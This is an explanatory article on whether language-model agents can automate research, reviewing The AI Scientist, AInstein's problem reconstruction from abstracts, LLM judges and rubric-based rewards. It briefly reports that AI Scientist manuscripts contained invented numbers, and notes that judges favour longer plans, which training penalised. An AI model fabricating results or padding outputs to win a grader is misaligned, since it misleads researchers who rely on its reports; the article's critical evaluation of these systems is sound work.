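# Can language-model agents automate research? Generating problems from papers, solving them, and judging the results

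## What automating research means and how it can be tested

Automating research means having software do some or all of a scientist's work: choosing what to study and how, running the experiments or calculations, writing up the results and judging whether they hold. Computer programs have done parts of this work since the 1970s. Since 2024, systems built on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate more) have attempted the whole sequence, mostly in machine learning, where an experiment is a computer program and needs no laboratory. People disagree about how well these systems do, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they test them.

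### The stages of research

Suppose a baker notices that her loaves rise less in winter. The cause could be the yeast, the oven or the flour, and she chooses to ask whether cold flour makes flatter bread. Her approach is to bake loaves in pairs, one with flour straight from the unheated storeroom and one with flour left overnight in the warm kitchen, keeping everything else the same. She carries out the plan by baking twenty pairs and measuring their heights with a ruler. She then writes a page for the bakers' newsletter with the heights and a recommendation. Another baker judges the work and asks whether the flour dried out in the warm kitchen, in which case the doughs differed in water as well as temperature.

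Researchers who study automation divide the research process in different ways. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that automate research, uses ten stages. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) uses three separate tasks. In the first, the system gets a set of earlier papers and a general direction, and must produce an idea with four parts: a problem, the gap in existing work, a motivation and a method. In the second, it gets a finished idea and must plan the experiments. In the third, it gets an idea, a plan and findings, and must write the paper. Because each task comes with its own inputs, a bad idea doesn't lower the score for planning, but no single score covers the whole job. For example, a system that is given the question "does cold flour make flatter bread?" isn't tested on whether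 it would have chosen that question or wasted months studying the yeast.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, observes that even in the best-known demonstrations of systems that run from idea to finished paper, humans still chose the research area and which outputs to show.

Some stages of research are also much easier to check than others. A reviewer can run code to see whether it works, or compare a measured number with a known one, but can only give an opinion on an untested idea. Ding and colleagues note that, at the judging stage, one language model often rates another's work.

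### Agents, contamination and judges

An *agent* is a language model run in a loop with tools such as search, code execution and file access, so it can work through many steps. For example, it can run code, read the error message, change a line and try again. The *harness* is the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions, memory and stopping rules. The same model may do well in one harness and badly in another, so a test result applies to the model and harness together.

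A model's *training cutoff* is the date its training data ends. Testers care about it because of *contamination*, which is any exposure of the tested model to the answer. If the baker's page came out before the cutoff, an agent that proposes warming the flour may only be repeating it. If the agent can search the web, it may find the newsletter.

Researchers can look for contamination by comparing a model's performance on material from before and after its training cutoff. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for an automated reviewer, a language model that predicts whether a conference accepted a given paper. Its measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rates on accepted and on rejected papers. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. The reviewer scored 69 per cent on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and 66 per cent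 on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen. The paper concludes that contamination may exist but had at most a minimal effect. The three-point drop is no larger than the error margins (four points and three), so it may also be noise.

A reviewer like this is an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output. Judges often work from a *rubric*, a list of specific conditions that they check one by one. A rubric for the baker might require taking both lots of flour from the same sack, keeping the water constant, and baking at least ten pairs. Rubrics make grading more repeatable, but they limit it to the conditions their writers thought to include.

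LLM judges are common in research agents. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) examined 139 public code repositories related to such agents. Of these, 48 use an ordinary program to decide whether to accept a piece of work, 33 use a language model, and 19 use both. The other 39 have no acceptance check, though the collection includes libraries and curated lists, which hardly need one.

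How well AI judges perform depends on the task. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI-written reviews of journal articles were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. This is strong evidence that AI can review articles well, but weaker evidence that it can tell true findings from false ones, because human reviewers also miss major errors.

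### Validity, novelty and importance

The baker's finding is *valid* if cold flour does flatten loaves. It is *novel* if nobody knew that already, though an old baking manual may well describe it. It is *important* if it makes enough difference to what bakers do. A result can have any of these properties without the others, so a test that measures one may not measure the rest.

Validity is the easiest to test, at least in principle, because the experiment can be repeated, in this case by baking the loaves again with the water held constant. Novelty is harder because an idea is new only if no earlier source contains it, and a reviewer may overlook the one manual that does. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) found that an automated system labeled "micro-batching" as a new idea, although it is a standard way of training a model on a few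 examples at a time.

Ding and colleagues separate novelty as judged, where a panel or a model rates an idea as new and interesting, from novelty as valid, where the idea turns out after testing to be both new and true. Of the 24 working systems they examined, only nine came with any reported method for checking novelty. (The count is rough. A second coder, working from abstracts alone, agreed with the first on this item 60 per cent of the time.)

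Importance is harder still to test. An answer can be right when it is given, but a question's value becomes clear only later, through what the research community does with it, as *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) explains.

### Grading without an answer key

An exam works because the examiner has the answers. An open research question has none, and testers have found four ways round this.

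Test designers can hide a published study's conclusion and ask the agent to reach it. This yields a large supply of questions with published answers, but a good answer that differs from the published one may score badly, and the model may have seen the study in training. According to *TruthInsightBench* (2026), most existing benchmarks (standard test sets) for scientific agents build the task, the data and the rubric around a published study in this way.

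Asking experts to grade the work lets the question be as open as real research, but expert graders are scarce, slow and sometimes inconsistent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had researchers grade agents' attempts at questions from their own unpublished papers. Each grading required an expert on that exact question and took days of work, and the study covered two papers.

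An agent can be graded by a score, such as the accuracy of a model it has to improve. This makes grading easy, objective and repeatable, but excludes any question that a number can't settle. Kirgis and colleagues give examples of what is left out, such as choosing which hypotheses to consider, or recognising that an approach has failed and starting over.

In mathematics, an agent can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a proof checker can then verify every step by computer. This establishes validity about as firmly as any method can, provided that the formal statement matches the intended problem. It does not show whether the result is new or important.

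The clearest successes in Ding and colleagues' survey depend on automatic scoring or proof checking. FunSearch, for example, produced new mathematical results by having a language model write programs and a separate evaluator run and score them.

### Early programs that rediscovered laws

Researchers were testing whether programs could rediscover known results long before language models existed. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (Langley, 1979) describes a program that used simple rules about trends and constants to find versions of Ohm's law, Coulomb's law, the ideal gas law and Kepler's third law from tables of data.

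The first BACON program shows how far such rules can go. It was given three imaginary planets at distances (*D*) of 1, 4 and 9 from their sun, with orbital periods (*P*) of 1, 8 and 27. Distance and period rise together, so the program tries their ratio, *D*/*P*, which is 1, 1/2 and 1/3. This ratio falls as distance rises, so the program multiplies the two to get *D*²/*P*, which is 1, 2 and 3. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies those as well and gets *D*³/*P*², which is 1 for all three planets. The program treats a constant value as a law, and this one is Kepler's third law.

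The numbers come out so neatly because people made them up. Heeffer's *Models of Scientific Discovery* quotes the program's makers as admitting that the data "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly". BACON.3 worked with realistic planetary figures and a tolerance for error, but people still chose the columns of data. The researchers told a later version to look at sines when it searched for the law of refraction, which relates the sines of two angles. Heeffer objects that this instruction reveals what the program was supposed to discover.

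People can also find laws in prepared data. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports an experiment in which 14 people tried to find a formula linking two sets of numbers, without knowing that these were planetary distances and periods. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close, using search methods similar to BACON's. So BACON may be a fair model of how people fit formulas. But more than a quarter of the participants found the law once someone had chosen the right two quantities for them, which suggests that much of the original discovery was choosing those quantities.

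*Searching for What Matters* (2026) notes that early discovery systems generally worked with fixed variables and a predefined family of hypotheses. Some still went beyond rediscovering known results. According to Ding and colleagues, Adam, a robot that ran its own yeast experiments, became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously in 2009.

### The AI Scientist

Language models removed the need to fix the variables in advance. In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners released a system that takes a research direction and produces a complete paper, described in *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024). A person supplies a template, which is a small working experiment such as code that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The system proposes ideas, scores them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches a database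 of papers to discard ideas too close to existing work. A coding assistant then alters the template and runs up to five rounds of experiments, with up to four attempts to repair each failure. It writes the paper section by section from its notes. Each paper cost less than 15 dollars.

The study reported that some of these papers exceeded the acceptance threshold of a top machine-learning conference, based on scores from its own LLM judge. On 500 real conference papers, the judge accepted 31 per cent of those that the conference had rejected, against 17 per cent for human reviewers in a comparable experiment. It rejected a smaller share of good papers than the human reviewers did.

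Beel and colleagues then ran the system themselves, on a task about making recommendation software use less energy. Five of twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. In one that ran, the reported accuracy improved but computation increased, although the goal was to reduce it. Several manuscripts contained invented numbers. They compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but also called the system a significant leap forward because a full paper took only three and a half hours of human effort. They used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, so these failures are those of an early system.

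The second version, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), does not use the template. It writes its own code and runs many variants of an experiment in parallel, and a language model picks the most promising to extend. The team submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop received 43 submissions, and its reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated but not which. One manuscript scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed with the organisers beforehand.

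That paper reports that penalising abrupt changes in a neural network's internal representations during training did not significantly improve how it handled new combinations of familiar parts. Yamada and colleagues checked the code and found that about 57 per cent of the data overlapped between training and testing, which could undermine the results. According to the team's summary, the reviewers criticised the motivation, the single type of network and the narrow range of experiments. The team still thought the paper a borderline accept for a workshop, but passing review had not established that its numbers were sound.

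Lu and colleagues published their journal account of the project in *Nature* in March 2026. They report an acceptance rate of 70 per cent for the workshop and 32 per cent for the main conference, and they judged that none of the three manuscripts met the main conference's standard.

### What one acceptance is worth

People selected the three manuscripts in two stages. They first picked three of about forty ideas that the system had generated. The system then ran each idea several times from different random starting points, and people picked the best manuscript for each. Nobody edited the text, the code or the results. Lu and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, since without it the system would have produced the same papers along with others. That is true, and it is enough for the study's purpose, because Yamada and colleagues say explicitly that they wanted to know whether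 the system could produce at least one paper that survives review, not how often it does.

Anyone relying on such a system needs to know how often it succeeds, and a single success is poor evidence of that. If each paper had a one-in-five chance of acceptance, independently of the others, a team that submitted three would get at least one accepted about half the time (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). With ten papers, the chance rises to almost nine in ten. The Sakana team reported its two rejections, but papers are cheap to generate, and as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. Peer review is also noisy. When NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

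Developers can reduce selection bias by reporting every attempt. In the sample that Ding and colleagues coded, the developers of 16 of 24 systems gave some account of how they selected results. Fujimura went further and published five consecutive, unfiltered runs of an agent that chose its own questions. All five produced a complete paper, and AI reviewers rated them at or near workshop level. However, Fujimura discloses that the first run was a pilot, and that the decision to count it came after three of the later results were in.

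## Rebuilding problems from abstracts and solving them on paper

Judging complete papers is slow. A faster test is to hide a published paper's answer and ask a model to propose its own method, without running experiments. Each paper takes only a few model calls, so the test can cover many papers.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt problems from the abstracts of 1,214 machine-learning papers and had language models solve them on paper. They also asked 20 researchers to compare machine proposals with human ones without knowing which was which. They report that the best model solved more than 70 per cent of the problems, seldom by the published method. They took this as a sign of real problem-solving rather than recall, but the evidence for that is weaker than these two results suggest.

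### Writing the problem statement

A *reconstructed problem* is a statement of the question that a published paper answered, written to avoid revealing the answer. *Solution leakage* is any hint of the answer that remains in the statement. In AInstein, a language model called the Generalizer reads a paper's abstract and writes the problem in two or three sentences. Its instructions are to keep the scientific challenge and all the constraints, and not to hint at the method.

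These two aims conflict. Suppose the baker's page recommends leaving flour in the warm kitchen overnight. "How can a baker manage the temperature of flour so that loaves rise in winter?" leaks most of the answer. "How can a baker make better bread?" leaks nothing, but almost any decent recipe would answer it. A good reconstruction is something like "Why do loaves rise less in winter, and how can a baker prevent it?" The published answer is easier to hit on when the problem statement leaks it, and a vague statement is easier to satisfy with some other answer.

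A language model scores each statement for fidelity to the original problem, abstraction (whether important details are missing), ambiguity and leakage. Mishra and colleagues average these scores into a penalty from 0 to 10, where lower is better. The penalty was about 2.5 for statements by the two larger models in the study and 3.5 for those by the smallest.

Even when problem statements give away little of the answer on average, a single statement can give away a lot. One is about a "mixture of experts", a neural network divided into parts of which only a few process any given token (a piece of text). The problem is how such a network can automatically determine the number of experts to activate for each token. The abstract's answer begins with a method "that enables each token to automatically determine the number of experts to activate", which is nearly the same wording. The solver still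 has to find a mechanism, which is real work, but the decision about what the mechanism should do came from the paper. The programs that rediscovered Kepler's law had a similar advantage, because someone had already chosen the columns of data.

### Drafting and criticism

A second model, the Solver, receives only the problem statement. It cannot search or run code, so it is an agent only in a loose sense. This setup tests what a model can do with *parametric knowledge*, the knowledge stored in its parameters during training.

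The Solver writes a proposal of three to five sentences. An internal critic, which is the same model with different instructions, scores the draft for novelty, feasibility and completeness, and accepts or rejects it. After a rejection the Solver revises, up to 20 times. The draft then goes to an external critic. If that critic rejects it, the Solver makes a new attempt using both critics' comments, again up to 20 times. One problem could take 400 drafts, but 59 per cent of problems needed only one external round, and the median problem took five or six model calls.

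Mishra and colleagues used a second, external critic because models often fail to improve their own work, and sometimes make it worse, without an outside signal that it is wrong. This critic answered only yes or no, because a score would give the Solver something to optimise.

They used three models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Alibaba's Qwen-235B and Mistral's Mistral-24B. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each model took a turn as problem writer, Solver and external critic, which gives 27 combinations. In nine of them, the same model is both Solver and external critic, which makes the criticism less independent. All three models date from 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026.

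### Success Rate and Rediscovery

Once the loop has finished, a separate LLM judge grades the proposal twice.

*Success Rate* is the share of all problems whose proposals reach a threshold score. The judge reads the problem statement and the proposal and gives a score from 0 to 5. A 5 means that the proposal solves every aspect of the problem, a 4 that it is nearly complete, and a 3 that it leaves key parts unresolved. The metric's description sets the threshold at 4, but the headline figure of more than 70 per cent counts only proposals that scored 5.

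For *Rediscovery*, the judge reads the paper's original abstract and the proposal, and scores how far the ideas overlap. A 5 means the proposal directly states the paper's core idea or main method. A 4 means it captures the main thrust "with minor variations in approach or implementation". The headline figure again counts only 5s. The denominator appears to be all 1,214 papers, since the highest rate, 19.11 per cent, corresponds to 232 of them. However, the paper describes Rediscovery as a test of whether a *successful* solution matches the human one, which suggests dividing by the number of successes.

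The difference between a 4 and a 5 can be very small. One worked example in AInstein concerns a Hopfield memory in hyperbolic space. A Hopfield memory stores patterns and, given a damaged or partial one, returns the stored pattern that fits best. Hyperbolic space is a curved space where the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as a tree has more twigs towards its edge, so it suits data with a branching structure.

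*Hyperbolic Neural Population Geometry Benefits Computation* (2026), a different paper from the one in the example, defines a memory of this kind. Its update rule is

$$H(v) = \operatorname{Exp}_v\left(\sum_\mu w_\mu(v)\,\operatorname{Exp}_v^{-1}(\xi_\mu)\right)$$

Here *v* is the query and the *ξ* are the stored patterns. The inverse map turns each stored pattern into an arrow that starts at *v*, points towards the pattern, and is as long as the distance between them. The rule takes a weighted average of these arrows, and the outer map moves *v* along that average to a new point.

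A Solver might propose a hyperbolic memory with a different rule for moving the query. This proposal would score 5 if the published paper's core idea is the curved space, but 4 or less if it is the update rule. The headline figure would count the same proposal as a rediscovery in the first case and an original alternative in the second.

### Scores on 1,214 papers

The large test used 1,214 papers accepted at ICLR 2025: all 213 in the top category, all 379 in the second, and 622 of the 3,111 posters. Each range below covers nine combinations of problem writer and external critic, given as percentages of all 1,214 papers.

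| Solver | Success, score of 5 | Success, 4 or 5 | Rediscovery, score of 5 | Rediscovery, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70–79 | 89–93 | 14–19 | 75–84 |
| Qwen-235B | 39–51 | 80–88 | 6–9 | 62–72 |
| Mistral-24B | 31–44 | 74–83 | 4–9 | 54–68 |

The choice of Solver affects the strict success rate far more than the choice of external critic. With the problem statements held fixed, changing the critic moved GPT-OSS-120B's rate by less than four points, while replacing GPT-OSS-120B with another Solver lowered the rate by more than 25 points.

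The last two columns complicate the headline. GPT-OSS-120B rediscovered the published method at most 19 per cent of the time on the strict count, but at least 75 per cent of the time if a 4 also counts. The same grades therefore support two nearly opposite summaries, that the model rarely found the published method or that it usually found the main idea and differed in the details. Mishra and colleagues report both columns and build their argument on the strict one. The judge's 4s may have been too lenient, but if so, its marks for success may have been too lenient as well.

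The judge for the figures above was almost certainly GPT-OSS-120B, although the caption of the results table and the text disagree. The methods section names GPT-OSS-120B, and so does the description of a robustness check in which the team replaced it with Qwen3-235B as judge and obtained a second table with different numbers. In one of the 27 combinations, then, the same model wrote the problem and also drafted, criticised, approved and graded the solution.

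Favouritism by one judge doesn't explain GPT-OSS-120B's rank as the best Solver, because it also came first under the Qwen judge. Under that judge, its strict success rate rose to between 82 and 88 per cent, while its strict rediscovery rate stayed between 14 and 18 per cent. Li, Torres-Garcia and colleagues designed *FrontierScience Bench* to guard against such favouritism. They removed the methods sections from 88 AI papers, asked models to predict what the sections contained, and graded the predictions by majority vote among several LLM judges, with a rule to keep models from judging their own work.

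Results also depended on which model wrote the problem statement. When GPT-OSS-120B solved statements it had written, it strictly matched 17 to 19 per cent of the papers and succeeded on 70 to 74 per cent. On statements by the other two models, it matched less often (14 to 17 per cent) but succeeded more often (76 to 79 per cent). This would be expected if the other models' statements were vaguer or leaked less. The penalty scores don't show which explanation is right, since Qwen-235B's statements scored about as well as GPT-OSS-120B's.

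The success rate varied little with a paper's standing. With GPT-OSS-120B as both Solver and critic, it was 69 per cent for papers in the top category, 78 per cent for the second and 72.5 per cent for posters. Mishra and colleagues find this counter-intuitive and suggest that a paper's novelty or impact does little to hinder the model. Another possibility is that the success score doesn't reflect how hard a problem is.

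The published numbers allow a rough check of what the success score measures. When a proposal strictly matches the published method, there is outside evidence that it works, because the method was tested and reviewers accepted the results. Matching proposals should therefore get full marks for success more often than the rest. In the combination with the 232 matches, the judge gave full marks for success to 899 of 1,214 proposals, and the paper counts 721 as "novel and valid". If that label means full marks without a strict match, which is consistent with the other columns, then 178 of the 232 matching proposals got full marks (77 per cent), compared with 721 of the 982 others (73 per cent), a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

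The judge may have been grading how completely a paragraph addresses the problem statement, which a proposal can do whether or not its method would work. It seems less likely that the alternatives really are as good as the published methods, since that would be remarkable for paragraphs that took a handful of model calls.

### The blind comparison with human solutions

The expert study is better evidence because it doesn't depend on an LLM judge. Mishra and colleagues recruited 20 AI researchers, from doctoral students to faculty, four in each of five specialities. Each researcher compared eight pairs of anonymous solutions, judging which was more feasible to implement, which would more plausibly solve the stated problem, and which was more original, with ties allowed on each question. The problems came from submissions to ICLR 2026, which are newer than the models' training data. GPT-OSS-120B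 was the Solver throughout, and the external critic was either GPT-OSS-120B or Mistral-24B.

Twenty people each compared eight pairs of solutions, for a total of 160 comparisons. They rated each comparison on three dimensions, which produced 480 ratings, but 480 isn't the sample size. About two-thirds of the comparisons were between a machine solution and a human one, and the rest were between the two machine versions.

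Excluding ties, the experts judged that the machine's solution solved the problem better than the human work in 73.5 per cent of comparisons (61 of 83) and was more original in 65.2 per cent (58 of 89). There was no significant difference in feasibility. The advantage in originality was clear only when GPT-OSS-120B was also the external critic (72.1 per cent). With Mistral-24B as critic, the experts judged the machine's solution more original in 58.7 per cent of comparisons, which could be due to chance.

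Half of the 160 comparisons concerned 20 shared problems, so an average of four experts judged each of these, which makes it possible to measure how much they agreed. The overlap also means that the comparisons are not independent. The study's significance tests assume that they are, and therefore understate the uncertainty. The result for solving the problem is lopsided enough that it would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but the result for originality might not.

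The measure of agreement is *Fleiss' kappa*, which compares how often raters agreed with how often they would agree by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*P* is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same answer to the same item, averaged over the items. Four raters form six pairs, so if they split three to one, three of the six pairs agree and that item contributes 0.5. *Pₑ* is the agreement expected if raters answered at random but gave each answer in the same overall proportion. Kappa is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

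In this study *P* was 63.5 per cent and kappa was 0.24, so *Pₑ* was about 52 per cent. Out of every 100 pairs of experts, about 52 would have agreed by chance, and 63 or 64 did agree. The 11 or 12 additional agreements were about a quarter of the 48 that were possible beyond chance.

The experts' preference can still be real despite the low kappa, because random disagreement pulls preferences towards an even split and makes a real advantage look smaller than it is. But the low kappa does make any single verdict less reliable. Specialists who read the same two sketches often disagreed about which was better, probably because a few sentences don't contain enough to decide. This disagreement also limits how well anyone can validate an LLM judge against these experts.

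The comparison favours the Solver in one respect, because it wrote for the same problem statement that the experts read, and its critics had already rejected drafts that didn't seem to solve that problem. The human researchers were working on their own problem, which the statement reduces to two or three sentences, so anything they did for reasons the statement omits would seem irrelevant.

One problem from the study's other comparisons, reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from images, shows how closely a proposal can follow the problem statement. The statement requires using prior information adaptively, "based on local surface characteristics", and sampling without bias across varied parts of the scene. Mistral-24B proposed "Locally Adaptive Prior Modulation", which adjusts the priors based on local surface characteristics, and "Heterogeneity-Aware Sampling". These component names restate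 the two requirements. The proposal therefore covers everything in the statement, but whether a network could learn to do these things remains open.

The human work was not all strong either. The problems came from ICLR submissions, which the conference had not necessarily accepted, and at least one of the papers appeared at a different conference.

A second contest gave the opposite result. Mishra and colleagues themselves judged anonymised pairs of solutions in a tournament that included the original human abstracts, which won 17 of their 18 decided comparisons. The paper still describes the models as competitive with human abstracts, which is hard to reconcile with that record. One match concerned dividing three-dimensional scans into objects when labelled examples are scarce. The human abstract proposed transferring knowledge from an existing model for flat images, while the machine's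 solution was to generate artificial training examples. The evaluator found the human approach more pragmatic and more powerful.

The tournament was small and has its own bias, since a real abstract is easy to recognise and usually reports results. But human work lost about three in four comparisons in the first contest and won almost all of them in the second, so the way testers present the human solution evidently matters a great deal.

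### Known methods and untested ones

The worked examples in AInstein help to show what the proposals that didn't match were like.

One problem is how to keep *graph neural networks* *calibrated* when new data differ from the training data. These models make predictions about connected things, such as papers that cite one another or people in a social network. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 per cent of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence are right.

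This example comes from *Spiking Graph Predictive Coding for Reliable OOD Generalization* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's solution is based on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes on only the errors. Each layer of the network makes a prediction, compares it with its current state and corrects the difference over several rounds. The size of the remaining error indicates how far to trust the result. On a standard set of linked research papers, an ordinary graph network's accuracy fell from 89.8 per cent to 43.5 per cent when the data shifted, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.02 to 0.39. With the new method, that gap was about 0.01 on the shifted data.

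The language models proposed something close to Bayesian methods and temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant after training to make its predictions less confident. Ren and colleagues point out that these existing approaches often fail when the data shift, which is the situation the problem is about. A judge comparing such a proposal with the abstract would correctly find no match, but it would be wrong to count the proposal as a discovery, because the method and its weakness are already known.

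Another example is the problem of making AI agents faster. An agent normally waits for each step to finish before starting the next. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) applies a technique that computer processors have long used. A small, fast model guesses what the slow step will return, and the system starts the next step based on that guess. If the guess is right, the next step is already under way. If it is wrong, the system discards that step and continues as usual.

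GPT-OSS-120B proposed storing the results of earlier calls for reuse and grouping calls into batches. Mistral-24B proposed compiling the agent's decision rules into a program that runs locally. Mishra and colleagues class both as implementation-level optimisations that miss the central idea. That seems fair, though GPT-OSS-120B's proposal comes closer, because Ye and colleagues also store results. However, they store results for calls that the agent hasn't made yet. Storing only past results helps when the same call comes up again, which is rare in a game of chess, one of the tasks they tested.

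The inventors of the published idea had to work out how much it could help and then measure the benefit. In the simplest version, the method makes no guesses during a step that has itself benefited from a correct guess, so at most every other step can benefit. If guesses are right with probability *p*, the share of steps that benefit is *p*/(1 + *p*). Even perfect and instant guessing would therefore save only half the time, and guesses that are right 55 per cent of the time could save at most 35 per cent. In the experiments, guesses were right up to 55 per cent of the time, and the largest time saving was 20 per cent.

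AInstein did not test any of its proposals by running them, so no such figures exist for the two language models' proposals or any others in the study. Its Success Rate measures whether a reader finds a method convincing, which is some evidence that the method is valid, but much weaker evidence than a trial.

### Whether few matches mean reasoning

AInstein's central argument is that a model relying on recall would reproduce the published solutions. The models succeeded without reproducing them, so AInstein concludes that they must have been solving the problems.

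The study's own safeguard creates the difficulty. Mishra and colleagues chose models whose training ended before the deadline for submitting the papers. If that worked, no model could have recalled these papers, and even a model that only recalled would offer older methods and rarely match them. Asked about winter loaves, it might suggest extra yeast, which is in every manual. That doesn't match the baker's answer, but a judge might well accept it. Recalling older work should therefore produce high success with few matches, just as reasoning should. The graph example looks like a case of this.

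The Solver is also instructed to find a "non-obvious, innovative solution", and its internal critic scores novelty. Both steer proposals away from the obvious approach, even when the human researchers used it, which would lower the match rate regardless of how well the Solver reasons.

If the model has never seen the paper, a match is arguably better evidence of reasoning than a miss, because the model has arrived unaided at a method that people have tested. The results for the three Solvers fit this view, since GPT-OSS-120B was the most successful and also matched most often. If so, the 232 strict matches may be the most impressive result in the study, though how impressive depends on how much the problem statements revealed and whether the models had seen the ideas before.

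Contamination could have come only through training, because the Solver couldn't search. A training cutoff before the submission deadline doesn't rule it out, since ideas often circulate in preprints and talks before submission. The ICLR 2026 problems in the expert study are safer. The risk is far greater in another version of AInstein, which Mishra, Sahu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025. It recasts landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical vocabulary. Training data certainly includes accounts of these discoveries, and models may still recognise them when the vocabulary changes.

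Mishra and colleagues answer some of these objections. They checked the LLM judge against a second judge and against human experts, and the experts worked on problems too new for the models to have memorised. These checks make it unlikely that the results come merely from one biased judge or from memorised papers. The objection about older methods remains, since a newer problem can still have an older answer. They acknowledge that LLM judges have inherent biases and that the study concentrates on AI research. They also tried their loop on ResearchPlanGen, a benchmark that grades research plans against checklists that fix in advance what a good plan should contain.

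The study is decent evidence for the more modest claim that models from 2025, with no tools and very little computation, could write short proposals that specialists often preferred to a summary of human work on the same problem. Such proposals are useful to a researcher who wants ideas to try.

### Ideas from other fields

Mishra and colleagues also report a limit, which they call the parametric knowledge boundary. The models did well when a solution combined techniques from within a field, but failed when it required bringing in an idea from another field. Their main example is speculative execution, a well-established technique in processor design that neither model applied to agents.

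Neither example is as clear-cut as it looks, because researchers had already drawn the analogy behind each published solution. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2024 that applied speculation, an idea from processors, to language-model agents by having a fast model draft plans for a stronger one to check. The models' failure was therefore partly a failure to recall or extend recent work in their own field. In the graph example, Ren and colleagues cite an earlier study that had used predictive coding, which comes from neuroscience, to improve the calibration of graph networks, though not on shifted data.

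*ResearchBench* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It breaks papers from 12 disciplines into research questions, background, inspirations and hypotheses. It reports that language models excel at retrieving the inspirations, and takes this as a sign that they can bring out new associations between pieces of knowledge. The two findings may be compatible, because finding a useful source is easier than thinking of one unprompted while writing a method. If that is the explanation, a Solver with access to a library might be noticeably better at borrowing from other fields than one working from memory. AInstein, by design, did not test this.

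## Grading research plans with checklists taken from papers

Mishra and colleagues graded proposals on whether they matched the published method and whether they seemed to solve the problem. A rubric taken from the paper is a compromise between the two, because a plan must meet specific requirements to score well but doesn't have to copy the paper.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had language models write such rubrics from thousands of papers, then used the rubrics to train and test a model. Their dataset, ResearchPlanGen, has 2,645 test problems: 685 from machine-learning papers, 1,496 from recent preprints on arXiv (a server for papers in subjects from physics to economics), and 464 from medical papers.

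### Extracting a goal and its rubric

A language model, Llama-4-Maverick, reads a whole paper and describes up to three insights in it. For each insight, it writes a research goal that describes the researchers' situation and constraints before they had the insight. It also writes a reference solution summarising what the paper did, and a rubric of 15 items, which it is instructed to limit to essential features, leaving out numerical results that nobody could predict. Another model, Claude-4-Sonnet, cuts each rubric to ten items and picks the best set of goal, rubric and solution, so each paper yields one problem.

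One goal in the test set is to develop a framework that improves the documentation language models read to learn how to use software tools. People wrote this documentation for other people, and it is often incomplete or wrong. The framework must keep rewriting it based on what happens when a model uses the tools. It must also be fully automatic, handle many tools and keep up as they change.

Five of the ten rubric items restate these requirements. The goal doesn't mention the other five, which are that the framework should:

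- learn by trial and error, as people do;
- explore a wide range of uses for each tool;
- decide when to stop revising by comparing successive versions of the documentation;
- cope with complicated inputs and sources of error;
- work with different language models.

An experienced researcher might well think of testing several models or a wide range of uses, but the stopping rule is more specific. A plan to stop revising once the model's errors levelled off would also be sensible, but a strict grader could fail it on this item, so the rubric still partly tests whether a plan matches the paper.

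The grader, another language model, finds the part of the plan that deals with each checklist item and checks that part against seven conditions. It must meet the whole item, explain in detail how to do it, have no overlooked flaws, give good reasons, avoid needless cost or complexity, raise no ethical problems, and agree with the rest of the plan. The item fails if any condition is violated. For example, a proposal to "update the documentation automatically using feedback" would fail because it doesn't explain how. The plan's score is the share of its ten items with no violations.

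### Using the score as a reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many outputs, each receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. A computer cannot check a research plan the way it can check a proof, so Goel and colleagues used the rubric score as the reward.

They trained Qwen-3-30B, which wrote eight plans for each goal. A frozen copy of the same model graded them, with the rubric and the reference solution in front of it. The plan-writer saw neither, so grading was easier than planning, and a model could usefully grade its own work. The reward for plan *i* was

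$$r_i = \frac{\text{items satisfied}}{\text{items in the rubric}} - \text{penalty}$$

The penalty was 1 for a plan of more than 750 words, because longer plans tend to cover more items and LLM judges tend to favour length. Training then compared each plan with the other seven:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}$$

Plans with a positive *A* became more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If the eight plans satisfied three items on average, a plan that satisfied five would count as a success.

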